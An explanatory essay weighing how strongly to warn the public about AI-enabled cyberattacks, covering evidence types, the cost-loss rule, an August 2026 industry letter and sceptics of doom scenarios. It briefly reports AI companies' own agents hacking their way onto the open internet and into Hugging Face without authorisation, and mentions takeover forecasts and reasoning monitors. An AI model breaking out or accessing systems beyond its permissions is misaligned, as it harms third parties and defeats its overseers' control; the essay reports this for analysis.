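# How strongly to warn the public about AI security threats

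## What a security warning claims and what can support it

A security warning is a public statement that computer systems are under attack or soon may be. Governments and security companies have issued such warnings for decades, and many now describe threats from artificial intelligence, such as criminals using chatbots to write malicious software or AI models finding weaknesses that human programmers missed. Some of these warnings rest on forensic records of real break-ins, and others on laboratory tests, trends, or guesses about the future.

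A threat is *documented* when someone other than the warner can examine a record of something that happened. It is *speculative* when the warner infers it from tests, trends or scenarios and can't point to a recorded case. Both words describe the evidence for a claim, so a speculative warning can still prove right, and people can misread a documented one.

The dispute is over how strong a warning may be, given its evidence. Strength includes both wording and reach, since a notice to hospital technicians and a front-page alarm may contain the same facts. Some people in the field would warn early, because by the time proof exists the damage may be done. Others would wait for evidence that outsiders can check. A third group cares less about timing than openness, and asks warners to state how likely the event is and how good their evidence is. Choosing between these positions requires knowing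 exactly what a warner is claiming, and warnings are often vague about that.

### How an attack runs

Most attacks pass through four stages, which *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a guide from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls survey, delivery, breach and affect. Suppose a hospital's staff log in from home through a remote-access program. During the survey, the attacker scans the internet for organisations that run this program and learns which version the hospital has. If that version has a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker could use, the attacker needs an exploit, which is a working method of using the flaw and usually a piece of code. Delivery means getting the exploit to a place where it can work, here the login page. Breach happens when the exploit works and gives the attacker unauthorised access. In the affect stage, which is the one the victims notice,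 the attacker takes over an administrator's account, spreads from machine to machine, copies patient records, and perhaps scrambles the originals and demands money to restore them.

Attackers can get in through programming mistakes, but the NCSC also lists legitimate features that they misuse, such as the small programs people can embed in Word documents, and user error, such as leaving a default password unchanged. Mistakes in code matter most to the argument about AI, because models can search code for them. A flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about is called a "zero-day", and no patch exists for it. Once the flaw is public, the maker can issue a patch, but attackers read the same announcements, and the NCSC notes that a specialist's private tool sometimes becomes widely available within days. Much of a warning's practical value is to people who have not yet installed the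 patch.

### Who warns, and what they can see

An AI company can see what people type into its own models and what the models answer. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of the account holders, 560 had used Claude to develop malware and 54 had used it to move from machine to machine inside a network. The sample includes only banned accounts with enough detail to classify. Events on the victims' computers are much harder for the company to follow, and it cannot see what an attacker does with a freely downloadable model on a private machine.

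Security firms guard clients' networks and investigate break-ins, so they see attacks from the victims' side, through the attacker's files and traffic. Their basic evidence is the indicator of compromise, a technical trace of an attack, such as a file fingerprint or a network address, that lets others look for the same attacker. *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine et al., 2023) describes how a single trace, once shared, can protect thousands of organisations. A trace can also go out of date quickly, because an attacker can change a program's fingerprint simply by recompiling it. An attacker's general methods change far more slowly, but defenders need much more effort to work them out. Indicators of compromise seldom show whether a person or an AI model wrote the code.

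Government agencies have secret intelligence, but much of their public evidence comes from others. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers have used, and SecurityWeek reported that the agency draws partly on open-source research and commercial threat-intelligence services. National statistics are also incomplete. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous twelve months, but that figure includes only incidents they had noticed and were willing to report.

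University groups, test laboratories and independent security researchers can examine software and any model they can access, but they rarely see attackers at work. Journalists often see the least, and many of their stories start from someone else's announcement. Far more people read the headline than the document it is based on.

### Five claims under one headline

The hypothetical newspaper headline "AI can hack hospitals" could fit five different stories.

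| Kind of claim | What "AI can hack hospitals" would mean | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Test claim | In a laboratory, a model broke into a copy of a hospital network | Anyone with the same model and the same test |
| Flaw claim | A model found a real hole in software that hospitals run | The software's maker and other researchers |
| Use claim | Criminals used a model while attacking a hospital | The AI company for the model, the hospital's investigators for the attack |
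| Uplift claim | Without the model the criminals would have failed or done less damage | Researchers able to compare attackers with and without AI |
| Forecast claim | Such attacks will become common, or much worse | Everybody, once the stated time has passed |

To support a test claim, a laboratory has to publish the tasks, the budget and the success rate. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, words such results with unusual care. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. The estimate assumes a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) per task, and it applies only to tasks like those in AISI's own narrow set. AISI adds that the budget cap understates what leading models can do. The estimate could therefore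 be too high or too low for an attack on a real hospital, where staff may notice the intruder but the attacker may use far more than 2.5 million tokens.

Claims that a flaw exists are the easiest to check. The finder reports the flaw, and an authorised organisation gives it a CVE number, which is its public identifier. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a published record must have a description and at least one public reference, and an invalid record stays on the CVE list with the status "rejected" so that anyone can see the mistake. A patch from the maker is stronger evidence, since the maker has little reason to repair a flaw that does not exist. In the hospital story, this evidence would establish that there was a way in, but not that anybody had used it. To count a flaw as exploited, CISA's catalogue requires reliable evidence that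 somebody ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Scanning, security research and proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that an exploit would work, do not count, but a failed attack on a decoy computer does, because the attacker meant to succeed. In May 2026 CISA repeated that an entry also needs a CVE number and clear guidance on what to do about the flaw, so a flaw that attackers are using can be missing from the catalogue because it has no remedy.

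A use claim needs two records, and different organisations hold them. The hospital's investigators can show that an attack took place, and if they publish indicators of compromise, other hospitals can search their own systems for the same intruder. Only the AI company can show what the attacker asked the model to do. The two records can't always be matched. Guru and colleagues discuss the case of somebody who clearly means harm and builds working malware with Claude, while the company has no evidence that the malware reached a victim. They designed their risk score to register such a person anyway, which makes sense for a company deciding whom to ban, but a newspaper would be wrong to report the same case as an attack on a hospital.

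Uplift is harder to establish, because nobody can rerun a crime without the model. The nearest substitute is a randomised trial. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND, measured the difference that access to AI made to 157 people attempting hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. It found no statistically significant uplift, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges even with AI. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which RAND published in June, five months after the trial ended, compared AI agents with humans. It concluded that the AI of April 2026 makes offensive skills much more widely available, even to people without expertise. A claim that AI does or does not provide uplift is therefore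 of little use without a date.

Attack statistics are a weaker basis for claims about uplift. Guru and colleagues found that, among the banned accounts they studied, the share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second. They concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their risk score also measures how worrying a case of misuse is, and they say it does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

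The remaining claim is that a larger harm is coming. No record can prove it, but a forecaster can show how they reached it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to do this. Modellers break a type of attack into parts, including how often each attacker tries, how likely each step is to work and how much damage a successful attack does. They estimate these parts for attackers with little or no AI to get a baseline, then ask experts how much a given level of AI performance, such as a benchmark score, would change each estimate.

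Invented numbers show the arithmetic. If 100 gangs each attack 10 hospitals a year, 2% of attempts succeed and a success costs £1 million, the yearly harm is

100 × 10 × 0.02 × £1 million = £20 million.

If AI doubles the attempts and lifts the success rate to 3%, the total becomes £60 million, three times the baseline. But experts will disagree about that 3%. If some say 2% and others 6%, the total can fall anywhere between £40 million and £120 million, and each further uncertain input widens the range. The modellers therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them to produce a spread of possible totals.

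*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to hacking and finds that the AI of the time raised the estimated risk in nearly all of its scenarios. Some of the estimates came from language models standing in for human experts, and in a few settings the models judged that AI tools would mislead attackers and slow them down. Outsiders can dispute each of these inputs today, but they can check the forecast itself only if it names an event and a time. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance did this at least roughly in June 2026, when it warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away (reported in Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now'*).

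### Likelihood and confidence

In a security warning, likelihood is the stated probability of the event, and confidence reflects the quality of the evidence behind that probability. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rulebook of the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, separates the two and bases confidence on the reasoning and sources behind a judgment and on how well the analysts understand the subject.

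Likelihood and confidence can easily differ. Suppose insurers have twenty years of records in which 2% of hospitals suffer a ransomware attack each year. An analyst who gives a particular hospital a 2% chance of an attack next year is stating a low likelihood with high confidence, because one more year of records would barely change the figure. Suppose instead that a single informant, who has been right once before, reports that a gang will attack this hospital on Friday. The analyst might put the chance at 70% but have low confidence in it, because one phone call could bring it down to 5%. Many forecasts about AI resemble the informant's case, with a striking number based on little evidence.

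Even experienced readers confuse likelihood with confidence. According to a paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, senior officials were confused when an assessment put both in the same sentence. Someone who reads "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" in a hurry may remember only the word "high". ODNI forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in one sentence.

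Most public warnings use a hedge, a word or phrase that limits a claim. "Could" is the most common, and it is a poor one because it is ambiguous. "AI could hack hospitals" may mean that a model has done this in a test, that an attack has some unstated chance of happening, or that the writer knows the evidence is weak.

### False alarms, misses and lead time

Weather forecasters have dealt with wrong warnings for longer than anyone in computer security. The National Weather Service's *Glossary of Forecast Verification Metrics* sorts forecasts and events into a two-by-two table. A hit is an event that forecasters predicted. A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not happen within the time stated or implied. For cyberattacks, a miss is a harmful event that nobody with a public voice warned of in time. Lead time is the time people have to protect themselves between a warning and the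 event.

Suppose an agency issues ten warnings of attacks on hospitals and four come true. The other six are false alarms, a false alarm ratio of 0.6. If eight such attacks happened, the agency also missed half of them. It could reduce false alarms by warning only when it has strong evidence, but it would then probably miss more attacks and give shorter notice of the others. Which error is worse depends on the consequences of each. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, notes that when the consequences of a miss are severe, forecasters may be justified in deliberately predicting a rare event too often, even if this causes many false alarms.

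Security warnings fit this table badly. A tornado forecaster knows by evening whether the tornado came, but an agency that warns of AI-run attacks on hospitals and gives no date can never be proved wrong, because the attacks could still come. A good warning can also prevent the attack that would have confirmed it. If the hospitals install their patches and no attack follows, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the agency raised a false alarm or prevented a disaster.

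## The case for warning before there is proof

People who want early warnings accept some false alarms to get enough lead time, because defences take so long to build. The hospital with the flawed remote-access program can install a patch within days if one exists. If the program is too old to patch, the hospital must find money for a new one, test it alongside its other systems and retrain everyone who uses it, which could easily take a year. Proof that criminals are using AI against hospitals will come from the hospitals they attack first, and any hospital that waits for it will have lost the time it needed to replace the program.

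Developers also learn what a new AI model can do before anyone else. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with advisers from more than 30 countries, notes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than their public ones and keep much of what they learn in their own tests private. Developers may therefore be able to give the earliest warning.

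The last reason to warn early is how quickly AI hacking skills can improve. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on a "capture-the-flag" exercise, a hacking contest in which players break into systems to find hidden text. Three months later, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76%. A hospital that set its yearly security budget in August would have planned around the lower score.

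### The open letter of August 2026

More than 100 companies signed OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, published on 27 August 2026. OpenAI lists Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories, along with banks and many firms that sell security products. TechInformed reported that the number of signatories had passed 150 by early September.

The letter opens, "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses." The signatories forecast that AI-enabled attacks "will become far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months, and they name hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk. They add that AI is already helping defenders fix weaknesses that have piled up for years. The "window" seems to be the time defenders have to do this work before attackers get equally good models.

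Most of the letter consists of requests. The signatories want every organisation to treat cyber defence as an emergency, second only to critical business operations, and to put other protections around any system it cannot patch without interrupting an essential service. They ask security companies to test defences continuously against the most capable models, governments to pay for the defence of services that lack staff or money, and AI companies to provide model access, funding and practical help. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) pointed out that the signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and announced no specific investments of their own. Many of them also sell the kind of tools they recommend, so a sceptic has reason to examine their evidence closely.

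The letter cites no recorded attacks, figures or probabilities. Axios supplied some background, including an attack on US water systems with what appeared to be an AI-generated exploitation script, but a single script cannot establish the letter's forecast about the coming months. The signatories also did not state how common AI-enabled attacks were in August, so an outsider would struggle to judge later whether they had become "far more widespread".

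Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the signatories, had put the case more guardedly seven months earlier in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", but he also criticized how others had warned. He thought that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices had used the language of religion and science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. In his view this made a backlash inevitable, and by 2025 politicians cared more about AI's opportunities than its risks.

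Amodei wants the response to match the evidence. He would have companies take voluntary precautions now, and governments begin with limited rules and add stronger ones only if the evidence supports them. He can consistently warn early and delay stronger rules, because people are free to ignore a warning, but a government can't easily undo the damage of a bad law.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem that AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. They write in their February 2026 report that policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective measures, but "waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable". The first edition gave a stronger warning about waiting, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes: delay could "even make mitigation impossible"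 if capabilities leapt suddenly.

Bengio and colleagues do not use the dilemma to argue for early warning or any other particular policy, and they recognize that acting too early has real downsides. They think the dilemma is most acute for the risks that scientists understand least, and they count cybersecurity vulnerabilities among the risks that now have robust evidence. In hacking, then, the missing evidence is mostly about how much worse attacks will get and how soon. A public warning is one way to deal with that uncertainty, because hospitals can prepare while governments keep collecting evidence.

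### When a company cannot rule out a danger

AI companies already take precautions without proof when their own products may be dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous abilities, requires stronger safeguards for any model that reaches the High or Critical threshold in one of several kinds of risk. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer for its user, it treated the system as High in biology and chemistry. The company had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called its choice precautionary. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers made similar decisions in 2025.

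In February 2026 OpenAI applied the practice to cybersecurity. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as High in that field, again without definitive evidence. The company said it was "taking a precautionary approach because we cannot rule out the possibility" that the model was capable enough to qualify.

A harder case came six months later. On 6 August, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was Critical in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, and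 set up monitors that read the model's written reasoning and trigger a security response to risky actions. It released the model on 3 September. OpenAI confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold.

The public had 27 days' notice, and a company that waited for confirmation might have given none. OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers first, then to more defenders. This is decent evidence for warning early, although OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the result both times. OpenAI confirmed that the ability existed, not that it had caused harm, and 27 days is of little use to a hospital that needs a year to prepare.

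Anthropic (2026) described the limits of this practice when it explained a rewrite of its safety policy. It reported that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. It had applied the safeguards anyway, at reasonable cost, but its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for asking the whole industry to act. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. Longer studies have not settled the matter, because more powerful models exist by the time the studies finish.

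The same month, Anthropic noted that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research. If this goes on, "we cannot rule it out" will soon be true of every new model, and the public will learn less from it each time.

### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have a formula for deciding when a risk is large enough to act on. Suppose that protection costs C and would prevent a loss L, and that the harmful event has probability p. Someone who protects pays C whatever happens. Someone who does nothing loses L with probability p, an average of pL. Protecting is cheaper on average when

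pL > C, which is the same as p > C/L.

Roulston and Smith (2004) apply the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. Each alarm costs six villagers an hour's work, worth $60 in total, and a wolf would kill perhaps three sheep, worth $600 in total. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to nine in ten of his alarms might be false.

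In an invented example, a group of hospitals can spend £2 million to protect against an attack that would do £100 million of avoidable damage, so protection is worthwhile if the probability of attack is above 2%. If the hospitals face 100 such threats, each with a probability of 5%, protecting against all of them costs £200 million. Never protecting costs about £500 million, because about five of the attacks happen. The hospitals therefore save about £300 million by heeding every warning, even though about 95 are false alarms. This is the strongest argument for warning early.

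The sum leaves out what false alarms do to the warner's credibility. Let each one cost K, the harm that follows when people take later warnings less seriously. The warner pays K only if the attack does not come, which has probability 1 − p, so it is worth speaking when

pL > C + (1 − p)K, which rearranges to p > (C + K)/(L + K).

With K at £3 million, the threshold is 5/103, or about 4.9%. In the run of 100 threats, the 95 false alarms now add £285 million, which raises the cost of heeding every warning to £485 million and makes warning only just worthwhile. The real size of K depends on whether false alarms make people stop listening.

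A warner people already doubt needs stronger evidence. If only half the hospitals act on a warning, protection costs and prevented losses both halve, but a false alarm may still cost the full £3 million, so the threshold for warning rises to 4/53, or about 7.5%.

Roulston and Smith model credibility by letting the share of people who obey depend on how readily the forecaster warns. In their simplest version, 30% of people respond to a forecaster who warns at a 30% probability, and 60% to one who warns at 60%. When precautions cost very little, the ordinary rule would have the forecaster warn at almost any probability, but the best threshold in this version is about 58%. That is close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather. The figure depends on an assumed link between false alarms and obedience, and on forecasts that are confident as often as not.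 When Roulston and Smith made confident forecasts rare and the audience very impatient with false alarms, raising the threshold reduced total costs by less than 5%, since such an audience ignores most warnings anyway. Even so, the rule that favours early warning can favour waiting once it accounts for credibility, without any new evidence about the threat.

### Missing probabilities and very large losses

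All these calculations need a value for p. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) explains the cost-loss rule to users of a European weather centre's forecasts. Their probabilities come from the centre's ensemble, which is many runs of its weather model from slightly different starting points. Nobody has an equivalent for AI-enabled attacks. The open letter gives no probability, and Amodei writes of his own essay that "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". "AI could hack hospitals" is compatible with a 1% chance, below the hospitals' threshold of 4.9%, and with a 40% chance, far above it. "We cannot rule it out" has the same problem, because it describes the tests rather than the probability of an attack.

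Amodei replies that nobody can predict the future with complete confidence and that people must plan as best they can. A better reply is that, under the rule, a warner needs to know only whether p is above the threshold. Someone who is sure that the chance lies between 10% and 60% can therefore warn at a 5% threshold. But such a warner could publish the range instead. Roulston and Smith add that anyone who issues a warning without a probability is implicitly guessing the audience's costs and patience. A bank with a large security team and a rural hospital with one technician have different thresholds, but a flat "act now" treats them alike.

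The other difficulty is that a warner can justify almost any alarm by assuming a large enough L. A forecast of catastrophe, such as the September 2026 warning of a takeover of the internet, puts L in the billions or more, so the probability needed to justify a warning shrinks towards zero.

| Protection cost (C) | Avoidable loss (L) | Credibility cost (K) | Warn when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
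| £2 million | £100 million | none | 2% |
| £2 million | £100 million | £3 million | 4.9% |
| £2 million | £100 billion | £3 million | 0.005% |
| £2 million | £100 billion | £3 billion | 2.9% |

The figures in the third row would justify a warning at odds of one in 20,000. No expert can tell such a risk from one in two million, so in practice whoever described the most frightening scenario would always win the argument.

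The fourth row contains an answer. If a false alarm about a catastrophe damages credibility in proportion to the catastrophe, K grows with L, and the threshold never falls below about 2.9%, however bad the scenario. This is an assumption, but it seems plausible, since people remember a false warning of disaster for longer than a false report of a phishing campaign. C would grow too, because nobody can protect a country against a £100 billion attack for £2 million. Amodei objects to the idea that no action is too extreme partly because of what regulation can cost when the danger turns out to be smaller than people feared.

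Defenders of the August letter can also argue that most of its recommendations are worth following anyway. Patches and better access controls keep out ordinary criminals as well as those with AI, so preparing for the forecast attacks adds little cost, and even a low probability of those attacks justifies it. This argument is persuasive for the patches, but it also means that the hospital should install them whether or not the forecast is right. The forecast is needed only to explain why the hospital should hurry.

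## The case for holding the alarm until evidence can be checked

Many people who defend networks for a living think a hospital needs security patches but can do without forecasts of AI threats. They want public warnings held back until other people can examine the evidence. Someone who suspects a danger could still tell a hospital or software maker privately.

### What a defender can use

Suppose two warnings reach the hospital's technician on the same morning. The first gives the name of the remote-access program, its vulnerable versions, a link to the patch and network addresses that the attackers have used. By lunchtime the technician can check the version, start the update and search the login records for those addresses. The second contains only the claim that AI could hack hospitals. The technician can only forward it to managers, and won't be able to tell them which systems are at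 risk when they ask.

In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) quotes Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security firm Expel, who says that forecasters who never have to show the steps between an idea and an attack can "assert an endless amount of science-fiction plots". Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, rejected the September 2026 forecast of an internet takeover for much the same reason. Asking for those steps is less demanding than asking for proof, because a forecaster can explain how an attack would get in and spread before anyone has carried it out. That explanation gives defenders something to look for and critics something to refute.

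Defenders also worry that alarm diverts money from basic security. *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024), from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, followed press reports that a British minister would call Russia ready to "cripple Britain" with cyberattacks. Chatham House argued that such language distracts from ransomware, espionage and basic measures that many organisations still neglect, such as malware prevention and staff training. It also thought the language helps Russia, which wants Western countries to look vulnerable. The comment gives no spending figures, so the diversion of money is plausible but unmeasured. A hospital board could buy an "AI defence" product with the money meant for replacing the old program. But the August 2026 letter asked organisations to patch, and a board that took it seriously would have spent more on the basics.

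The remaining harm is to credibility. Brenner (2026), in *AI Security Risks*, argues that an exaggerated scenario gives opponents an easy reason to dismiss the larger warning. Brenner directs this criticism at Amodei, who had made almost the same complaint about the alarmists of 2023 and 2024.

### Real threats, badly described

Few of these critics think AI hacking is harmless. Sabin found general agreement that AI makes attacks faster, cheaper and more capable. But some of them doubt particular scenarios. Notch calls a malicious swarm, a large group of AI agents working together, "far-fetched". Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, sees "zero chance" that Anthropic's most capable models could copy themselves and run outside data centres, because the models need what are in effect supercomputers.

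Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who leads threat intelligence at the security company SentinelOne, told Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, that people should take seriously the recent cases in which AI companies' own agents hacked their way onto the open internet. But he thinks others use those cases as an excuse to argue about doom at a time when businesses and open-source maintainers should be strengthening their systems. He objects to the reasoning that AI can hack everything, can therefore control everything, and will therefore kill everyone. The first claim may be partly true, but it does not establish the other two.

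Robert M. Lee and Rob T. Lee also want attention on present dangers. Robert M. Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, which secures industrial systems, writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* (2026) that attackers are already inside those systems, and that their security gets far less attention than that of office networks or AI models. Rob T. Lee, then at the SANS Institute, which trains security workers, thinks doom scenarios deserve an investigation, but in *Secure What Is Already Here* (2026) he asks people to return to "the work in front of us".

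If a stolen frontier model turned up running on criminals' machines, Tait would be wrong. Guerrero-Saade could accept that and still object to the leap from one stolen model to the end of civilisation.

### Cyber-doom scenarios

Sean Lawson, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, makes the academic version of that objection in *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2011). The paper examines hypothetical stories in which a cyberattack brings down critical infrastructure and causes economic or social collapse. In one, from a 2010 book by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, an attack destroys or disrupts all American infrastructure in fifteen minutes and kills thousands.

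Lawson thinks these stories persuade by drawing on fears people already have, of terrorism, of the unknown and of technology out of control. Early in the twentieth century, Americans worried that "wire devils" would crash the economy by telegraph. Labels such as "cyber-9/11" and "cyber-Katrina" evoke the emotion of disasters people remember. The supposed attacker changed from foreign spies to terrorists to hostile states and back again, with little evidence for any of them. Lawson's research on the cybersecurity debate also documents conflation, in which several different dangers are treated as one that looks bigger and is harder to respond to. In *The Rhetoric of AI Panic* (2026), he finds the same problem in a recent article about AI agents. In *The Day After 2* (2026), he applies the argument to AI companies that rehearse the aftermath of a catastrophic cyberattack. He accepts that planning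 is useful but complains that the press treats the rehearsal as evidence of the threat.

In his 2011 paper, he grants for the sake of argument that hackers could bring down infrastructure, and asks whether society would then collapse. Military theorists of the 1920s expected bombing to have that effect. Bombing destroyed more cities in the Second World War than in any other conflict, but it did not produce panic and paralysis, and Britain, Germany and Italy all generated more electricity during the war. Some areas of Hiroshima had power again within a day of the atomic bombing. In August 2003 a two-day blackout hit 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It cost between $4 billion and $10 billion, and one report attributed eleven deaths to it, but New Yorkers directed traffic themselves and a sociologist on the streets saw no panic.

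Lawson argues that the stories lead to bad policy. If officials think of hacking as war, they hand crime, espionage and political protest to the armed forces. In one case he cites, the US military took down a jihadist web forum, damaging bystanders' websites and undermining an American intelligence operation. If officials think of hacking as a disaster, they expect the public to panic and try to centralise control. His example is the proposed "Internet kill switch", which would have let the president cut American connections to the rest of the world. He compares it to the blackouts that governments imposed on their own cities in wartime. He favours spending on repair, maintenance and local organisations, which help in any emergency.

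His history is strong evidence against collapse but weak evidence against warnings about smaller harms. The 2003 blackout was very expensive, and an attack on a hospital can kill patients without disrupting the city around it. His work is perhaps best used to limit L, the loss in the cost-loss rule, so that nobody can justify an alarm by assuming the end of civilisation. A loss of $4 billion would still justify many warnings.

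Lawson and Michael Middleton further argued in C4ISRNET (2019) that 25 years of talk about a "cyber Pearl Harbor" had clouded America's view of real threats, so Russia's operations against the 2016 election surprised a country prepared for attacks on its infrastructure. But they also report that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had told Congress a few months earlier that "cyber Armageddon" was not the real threat. If the country's top intelligence official had already rejected the doom scenario, talk of it can't fully explain the surprise.

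### Criti-hype

Warning the public about a product can also advertise it. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's claims about a product's power but treats that power as bad. Vice applied the idea to predictions of AI doom. Suppose a company advertises a model that can break into anything, and a critic who has never tested it warns that criminals will soon be able to break into anything. Readers may take the untested claim as confirmed because an apparent opponent has repeated it.

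*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) defines AI hype as claims about AI that lack support from experiments or rigorous theory. It cites Vinsel's point that critics as well as developers describe AI in magical or superhuman language. By this definition, an unsupported claim is hype whether the speaker wants to attract customers or frighten voters. A critic can avoid hype by giving a test result with its limits, as AISI did when it reported an 80% success rate for tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

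But criti-hype is a fault in reasoning, and a conclusion reached that way may still be right. A critic who warned on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be able to break into hardened systems would have been repeating a claim by its seller, OpenAI. Less than a month later, OpenAI confirmed that the model met the company's Critical threshold. A strict follower of Vinsel could reply that the confirmation also came from the seller.

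### The warner's interest

Security workers use the term FUD, short for "fear, uncertainty and doubt", for alarm that helps sell something. In *Welcome to FUD-tier AI!*, a satirical newsletter written days after the open letter, Martin (2026) hints at that motive with a famous line from a 1960s British scandal, "Well he would, wouldn't he?"

Martin's more serious complaint is about accountability. In the same week as the letter, OpenAI published a further report on how its own agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. Anthropic, which had had similar problems, promised to use sandboxes (test environments cut off from the internet) by default. Martin pointed out that sandboxing had been standard in cybersecurity since about 2009 to 2011. He thinks AI companies should answer for their products like any other business, and that calling the problem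 a cybersecurity emergency obscures this. On this view, the alarm shifts the burden from the companies to everyone who has to defend against their products.

Sellers do exaggerate. Thais cites the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on a well-known image-recognition test to use the inflated result in its marketing. But a source with something to sell can still be right. Suppose that 20 of every 100 rumoured threats are real. A disinterested expert warns of 18 of the 20 real threats and 8 of the 80 false ones, so 18 of the expert's 26 warnings, or 69%, are true. A company with something to sell also warns of 18 real threats, but it warns of 48 false ones too, so only 27% of its warnings are true. A company that warned of everything would be right 20% of the time, and people would learn nothing new from its warnings. A company's interest can therefore make its warning worthless, but it is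 not evidence that the threat is false. To be believed, the company needs evidence that it could not have produced if the threat were imaginary, such as a working exploit that the software's maker can test.

Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed the 2026 petition Pacing the Frontier, rejects the accusation of hidden motives. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), he writes that everyone he knows who signed is sincere, and he suspects that some critics look for motives because the alternative is disturbing. His account is some evidence against deliberate deceit, but sincere people can still be wrong, and they are slower to notice mistakes that suit them.

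A company's motives can also explain almost anything it publishes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people who tried to use Claude for hacking, surveillance and fraud, which a cynic could call an advertisement for Anthropic's vigilance. Anthropic adds that, with one exception, the cases did not involve its Fable or Mythos-class models. That weakens any claim that those models are already helping criminals, but it also reassures their buyers, so a cynic could explain it too. Neither explanation helps anyone decide whether the cases happened.

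The sceptics have interests as well. SentinelOne and Expel sell security. Robert M. Lee urges industrial companies to get a better view of what is happening inside their systems, which is Dragos's line of business. Dragos (2026) announced on 4 November that it had hired Rob T. Lee as its first chief AI officer, seven weeks after he asked people to concentrate on present security work. Lawson has a book and a newsletter built on his thesis. Sceptics also have reputations to protect, since anyone who has publicly put a risk at "zero chance" will find it embarrassing to revise the figure. These interests don't prove the sceptics wrong, just as OpenAI's interests don't prove the letter wrong.

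### The price of waiting

The hospital in the earlier example needs a year to replace its remote-access program. Suppose attacks on the program begin in six months and investigators then take two months to publish proof. A hospital that starts work today is exposed for six months, while one that waits for proof starts in month eight, finishes in month twenty and is exposed for fourteen months. If attackers hit one hospital in the group each month and do £5 million of damage each time, the extra eight months cost £40 million.

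Defenders of the rule can reply that today's warning saves this money only if it identifies the program. Hospitals could not have worked out what to replace from a warning that "AI could hack hospitals." Somebody who knows the program can tell its maker and the hospitals privately, and Anthropic already shares intelligence from its misuse cases with authorities and industry partners. This reply is good for particular flaws but much weaker for a general jump in hacking ability, such as Astra's, where there may be no single flaw to report and thousands of hospitals need to bring forward their spending. Nobody can brief all of them and their funders privately.

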